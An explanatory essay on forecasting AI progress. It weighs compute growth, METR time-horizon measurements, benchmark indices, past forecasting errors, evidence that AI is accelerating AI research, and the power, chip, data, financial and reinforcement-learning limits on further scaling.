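Around 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. In a later interview, *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, Patel said Sanderson had been right.

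### Whether the inputs grew as forecast

Compute has grown at about the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, at least among the largest models. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4 would give about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used 5 × 10²⁶. In a later chapter, Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100 equivalents and draw a gigawatt. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had more than a million and drew nearly a gigawatt. Investment and chip production were also on his trend lines by mid-2025, but AI revenue was several months behind.

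OpenAI's pretraining results are harder to reconcile with the sum. In the autumn of 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models on a private set of text. The loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the figures.

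At Aschenbrenner's rates, effective compute should have grown several hundred-fold over those three years. If OpenAI's figures are right, hardly any of that growth went into better prediction, and most of the improvement users saw up to late 2025 came from post-training, which he had left out of his calculation. OpenAI may have used its more efficient methods to make models smaller and cheaper instead of more capable, which would leave the loss about the same. The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it split text into tokens after GPT-4 and concedes that the private set of text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

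Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76 on the company's scale. He expected further large changes at 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is the main weakness of counting orders of magnitude, because someone who forecasts the loss correctly still does not know what the model will be able to do.

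### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to measure ability in a unit with an everyday meaning. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model:

P = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, as in the ImageNet formula. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, because when t equals h the expression in the brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5.

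In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 over that period implies a doubling every 4.2 months. Such differences are normal because the rate depends on which models and tasks are included in the fit. In January, METR (2026) had found that revising its tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it was 196 days.

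These rates allow a test of simple extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. Doubling every 196 days would have raised this to 18 hours a year later, and doubling every 131 days would have raised it to 34. The result was 27 hours, between the two projections. In a rough poll around the start of 2026, about a dozen METR employees gave an average chance of 68% that the figure would pass 16 hours by the end of the year and 29% that it would pass 32. Extrapolating the trend worked well over this one year, although the change of tasks makes the comparison approximate.

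The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, so one or two lucky successes can change an estimate substantially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Critics object more to what METR measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that success half the time is a low bar and that the published curves for 80% success are far lower. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that every task must be one a computer can score, that few tasks involve penalties for mistakes or require working with others, and that METR timed a small group of people drawn largely from its own circle. These objections weaken the claim that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of an engineer's ordinary work. They weaken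 the measured rate of growth less, because earlier models were tested against the same success threshold and on the same kinds of tasks.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in March 2026 its coding agents could complete 23% of real research tasks that take two to four hours, and that in October they could complete 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. By this rough calculation, the time horizon at OpenAI doubled every five months, somewhat more slowly than in METR's tests. The October horizon was also much shorter, at about a twelfth of 27 hours.

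The gap is wider at the stricter standard of 80% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart at this standard were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths implied by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, a forecaster who uses benchmark results to predict when AI will automate research will choose too early a date, even with the right growth rate for the benchmark.

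Much of the difference probably comes from work that is hard to check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

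### A scale for all benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can cover a longer period than any single test. It uses a formula much like METR's:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

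The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was 5 points above the previous best and ahead of that trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. GPT-5.4 had scored about 156 in March, so scores rose about 18 points in eight months.

On this index, frontier models improved at a fairly steady pace while their training compute grew severalfold each year, and then they improved faster. This matches or slightly exceeds what Aschenbrenner's assumption of equal gains would predict. The support is weak, though, because the size of a point depends on the index's formula. Epoch AI could choose a different formula that keeps every model in the same order but turns a steady rise into a slowing one.

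The index also has the same bias as the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find a similar speedup on a measure where models had no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure.

By late 2026, Aschenbrenner had been about right on compute and had foreseen long reasoning and the shift from chatbots to agents. His central prediction, that by 2027 models would be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's job, including projects that take a person weeks, had not yet come true. Models could finish about half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks, and people still directed the work. The forecast had another year to run, but it was much closer to events than most expectations of 2024.

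### How earlier forecasts did

Aschenbrenner drew confidence from the number of people who had underestimated AI. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, known for never having lost a public bet. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A. Aschenbrenner picked cases that supported his argument, so they don't show how often forecasters overestimated AI. Forecasts recorded in advance and checked later are better evidence.

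| Quantity | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH in June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU in June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy of image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them, June 2022 | August 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
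| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | within three to six months | true at Anthropic but not generally by early 2026 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | first paid rides in June 2025 |

The first three rows come from a project by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the creators of MATH, who commissioned professional forecasters. Their forecasts were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 too low on MMLU, but 4 too high on resistance to tampering, which few developers were working on. Machine learning researchers had been even more pessimistic about MATH. One had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

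The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's 2025 review found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four measures, and AI experts had given 24.6%. For Olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts came closer, but both groups expected much less progress than occurred. All four measures were tests, and three covered mathematics or general knowledge, so the four forecasting errors are not independent.

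AI researchers' survey answers moved in the same direction. In 2022 the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, that date was 2047. The 13-year shift suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised the respondents, and that their earlier answers had little basis. The wording of the question affected the answers even more. For the full automation of all occupations, the median answer in the 2023 survey was 2116, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job.

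People have also expected too much. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began paid rides more than six years later, in Austin, with a few cars and an employee in each. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In a 2026 interview he said this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called the prediction clearly wrong.

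Forecasters mostly guessed too low when predicting models' test scores, while some of the best-known overestimates concerned how soon a product would work reliably in public use. A robotaxi that drives well 99 times in 100 is unusable, but a model can set a record on MATH by solving half the problems. Companies, unlike paid forecasters, also have reasons to announce early dates. Six forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's internal work. It suggests that forecasters should expect rapid gains on tests and allow extra time for AI to take over whole jobs.

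### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The timelines in several well-known forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, mainly because of a study for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, although this share was very uncertain.

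If that is right, AI progress has started to speed itself up, and Aschenbrenner's straight line is too simple for the years ahead. He expected this acceleration, but only after models could do a researcher's whole job. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

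The answer can be so short because each step takes less time than the one before. Suppose that developers now make a normal year's progress in six months, and that each such step halves the time needed for the next. The steps take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, adding up to no more than 12 months. In general, if the speed multiplies by s with each step, the whole series takes 12 / (s − 1) months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for s gives totals from 40 months down to 6. The result depends entirely on the speed-up continuing to compound. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, each further year's worth of progress will still take six months.

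The evidence does not yet show whether the speed-up will compound. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. OpenAI's flat pretraining results for those years are consistent with a slow period, though they come from a different company.

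Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an explosive acceleration in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports both views and calls Christiano's an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. It also notes that these forecasters belong to a small community; Cotra, for example, works at METR and is married to Christiano. They were mostly reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached a similar date from separate evidence.

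Mowshowitz accepts that the dates should move closer but thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow progress.

Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In a video essay of 13 November, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months, as quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason.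 Mathematics had been an early sign of what models could do before, and by 2026 they were solving famous open problems in it. The inference from mathematics to every field is the weakest part of his forecast, because proofs are unusually easy to check and Patel had once expected Olympiad gold to mean far more than it did.

Amodei has seen nothing surprising enough to change his forecast. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that models had advanced roughly as he had expected, from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work. Almost any steady improvement would fit this comparison, as it would Aschenbrenner's version.

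Ege Erdil, who worked on the studies of ImageNet and of Chinchilla's formula, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he also counted orders of magnitude, but reasoned that an enormous growth in compute had brought only a few major new abilities, such as playing games and using language, and that a machine able to replace a worker would need several more. He therefore thinks several separate jumps lie between GPT-4 and a remote worker, where Aschenbrenner assumed one more jump like the last.

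## Whether compute can keep growing and keep improving models

Most of these forecasts assume that training compute will keep growing severalfold a year and that each increase will improve models about as much as the last. Either assumption could fail on its own. A shortage of electricity could hold back training runs that were still worth doing, and developers with all the chips they wanted could find that extra compute improved their models less than before.

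### Epoch AI's estimate of the limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that the supply of each resource needed for training would allow by 2030, assuming that one company could get 10% to 40% of that supply.

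| Resource | Largest training run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electrical power would be the first obstacle to anything larger, followed by chips. Much larger runs would also be limited by delays within the network, because each layer can't start until the one before it finishes, however many chips share the work.

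In 2025, training compute was ahead of a path of fourfold growth a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown from their mid-2024 size to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, but Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. From there, compute would need to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, but developers now disclose so little that the list could easily be missing a larger one.

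Longer training runs had increased compute about 1.5-fold a year, but this source of growth is nearly used up. GPT-4's run reportedly lasted around three months, and Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to exceed a year because the methods used would be outdated by the end. If runs stop getting longer and chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute, compared with 1.7-fold a year after 2018.

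### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

This is about 6 gigawatts, when all the data centres in the United States used about 20 on average. In a later study with EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

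The largest AI data center in late 2026 had a capacity of about one gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

Companies' announced plans suggest that computing capacity will grow more slowly. The record for capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in Epoch AI's list of current and planned sites, the largest at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. Growing to that from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026 would mean doubling every 11 months. The list may be missing sites that companies have not announced.

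Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the usual time to build a very large data centre, and estimated four or five for Hyperion. The newer list has a large part of Hyperion running well before that, so builders can beat such estimates. Expanding the electricity grid is harder to speed up. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a new plant in the United States has recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten.

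Money is less of an obstacle to getting power. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as its chips. A developer can also split a run between sites on different grids if the links between them can carry enough data. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

### Chips and memory

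A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, chipmakers would have to provide about 100 million in total.

They had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if the total only doubled each year, it would pass 100 million in 2028. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

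A few developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share after five years would be 20% × (4/3)⁵, or 84%. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total.

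Memory is already in short supply. The 2024 analysis named memory as one of the two main limits on chip production, along with the specialised packaging that joins memory and processor in one unit. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC said supply agreements and orders for AI took up about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expected shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027. It expected shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

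AI companies seem to have coped so far by outbidding phone makers for memory, but they can't do that for long. If they use half of the memory now, taking all of it would only double AI companies' supply, which is less than a year's growth at the current rate. Further growth would have to come from new factories or chips that need less memory.

### Data

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a simple formula for how much compute a given amount of text can absorb. If D is the number of tokens, the best model has D/20 parameters, so:

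training compute ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

When developers scale model size and training text together, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so four times the compute needs only twice the text. Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, some 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. That would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens.

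Developers could fill the gap with pictures and video, which Epoch AI thought might add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens, or train on the same text several times. Nobody knows how much hundreds of trillions of tokens of video would improve a language model's reasoning, which is a large part of why the range for data in the table is so wide.

Models can also generate training text. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results and discard the bad ones. Epoch AI calculated that generating enough good text might take as much compute as training on it, doubling the total compute needed. Its estimates for 2030 don't include this source.

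### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet have paid for much of the growth in AI computing, mostly from the profits of their other businesses. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the five companies' infrastructure spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

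The gap between spending and cash flow would then widen quickly. By July, analysts expected about $730 billion of AI investment in 2026, up from $485 billion in January, according to The Next Web (2026). If spending overtook cash flow when both were $730 billion a year, the companies would need about $340 billion from other sources a year later and about $1 trillion the year after that.

The five hyperscalers raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In November, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest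 cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Anthropic's borrowing arrangements show both why lenders are willing to lend and what worries the Bank. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that money if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the rest, which also ranks behind it for repayment.

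Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deals support that conclusion, but they also tie suppliers' finances to those of their customers. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders in the same year.

In the long run, spending can't keep growing at the old rate, even if lenders stay willing. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling compute each year requires about tripling spending. The table starts from $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2027, a round figure that Epoch AI also uses.

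| Year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending doubles every year | Spending triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $8 trillion | $27 trillion |
| 2032 | $14 trillion | $32 trillion | $243 trillion |
| 2034 | $41 trillion | $128 trillion | $2,187 trillion |

The world's yearly output is a little over $100 trillion. Spending would exceed this in 2032 if it tripled every year, or in 2034 if it doubled. Investors would presumably stop long before then, unless AI had made the world economy grow far faster than it ever has. Developers can put off the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only until they have most of them.

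Compute would keep growing for some time after spending levelled off. If spending on chips had stayed flat from the end of 2025, the world's total would still have risen from 20 million H100 equivalents to about 90 million in three years, because each year's money would have bought 30% more computing power than the last. But yearly growth would have slowed from threefold to about 1.5-fold, and would have kept slowing.

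### What a slowdown would do to the forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth would mean for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. They also assumed that A grows like this:

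dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E, so slower growth in compute also slows the algorithms. If training and experiments grow together, the result is:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

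If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

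Whitfill and colleagues checked one of their assumptions on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. In both families, time horizon rose in nearly the same way with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly among the largest models. They do not consider this result decisive, and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

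Events since then have weakened the forecast. The longest horizon had reached 27 hours by November 2026, and at METR's latest rate it would pass a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, before the predicted slowdown begins. The model also leaves out the work of human and AI researchers, and Whitfill and colleagues say it would stop applying if AI could speed up research without more hardware. METR's study of Anthropic suggests this may have begun. It attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to AI doing research and none of it to faster growth in compute.

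The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, about when natural text runs out. By its estimate, progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. This applies only if the models of about 2030 still lack some crucial ability and reasoning training fails to add new abilities.

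### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever questioned how much more compute would achieve. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*). He thought that models needed to learn more efficiently, as people do, and that this required new ideas. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

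This view suited Sutskever's business. His company had raised $3 billion, far too little to compete with OpenAI on cluster size, and in the interview he called it "squarely an age of research company". But he had also done as much as anyone to promote scaling and still held OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars, so he had reasons to favor scaling too.

Nobody has yet tested his claim that another hundredfold increase in compute would not transform AI. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, and only one year has passed.

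### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, nearly all of a language model's training compute went into pretraining. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have put a growing share into reinforcement learning on problems where software or another model can check the answer. The resulting models also use far more compute each time they answer.

Reinforcement learning gets less information from each operation than pretraining does. Every token of text in pretraining gives the model a prediction to correct, while a model in reinforcement learning might write 10,000 tokens and learn only that its final answer was wrong.

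Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total compute at first because developers had done so little of it. Suppose that pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, and ten times more raises it to 200. Developers could therefore scale up reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only about doubling total compute. They can't do that again, because the next tenfold increase alone would raise the total to 1,100.

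Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued that adding compute to reinforcement learning brings poor returns. He compared two charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on a school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. At the slower rate, a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times as much training compute. Ord's figure was 10,000 times, because he treated the second slope as half of the first.

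The essay *How well does RL scale?* compares the gains from using more compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for answering. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times as much compute for answering to improve by the same amount. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, so the same improvement would take about a million times as much compute. The essay concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

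Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit comes from longer answers but disputes how long the added cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later.

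Epoch AI also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 is based on little data. OpenAI's charts contain only a few points, and the company removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one.

These replies weaken Ord's numbers more than his argument. Falling prices help people who want models as capable as last year's, but a developer that wants this year's best results still has to pay for long answers. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, as Epoch AI concedes, so prices for real work may be falling more slowly.

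### Why comparisons with 2018 have become harder

In 2018, training compute was a good measure of the computing behind a language model's answer, because producing the answer took so little. A network uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it processes. GPT-1, with about 110 million parameters, used about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to answer a multiple-choice question of 2,000 tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for one answer, more than 20,000 times as much.

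A model's score can now vary with how long the user has it reason before answering. On a chart that plots only training compute, gains from longer reasoning will look like gains from training. This is largely not a problem for the million-fold rise in training compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4, because GPT-4 normally answered without a long chain of reasoning. A comparison of GPT-1 with the models of 2026 would also need to include the compute used to answer.

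Serving users also competes with training for chips. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each used about a third of AI's electricity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply in May 2026, although the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A developer short of chips has to choose between training a larger model and serving more customers, so training runs could grow more slowly than data centres.

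### The results of 2026

Models kept improving in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined index. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining could no longer improve models.

In October, Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above trend because of more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company found no significant speed-up from AI in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or one of the explanations may be wrong. Google was also explaining its own product, and "organisational investment" could cover many things.

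These results are compatible with what Sutskever said, because he expected further improvement and most of the clearest gains came on tasks with checkable answers. They count against the stronger claim that scaling had stopped improving models by 2026.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think progress on tasks with checkable answers is a poor guide to progress on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

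The shift to reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect such a gap. Software can check a proof or a program, but a person has to judge the choice of a research question, and it may take months to see whether the choice was good. More compute should therefore bring large gains in mathematics and programming and smaller ones in work that people have to judge, until developers find a faster and easier way to judge it.

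The rejected papers are limited evidence, since leading AI conferences also reject most papers written by people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also argue that how fast people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.
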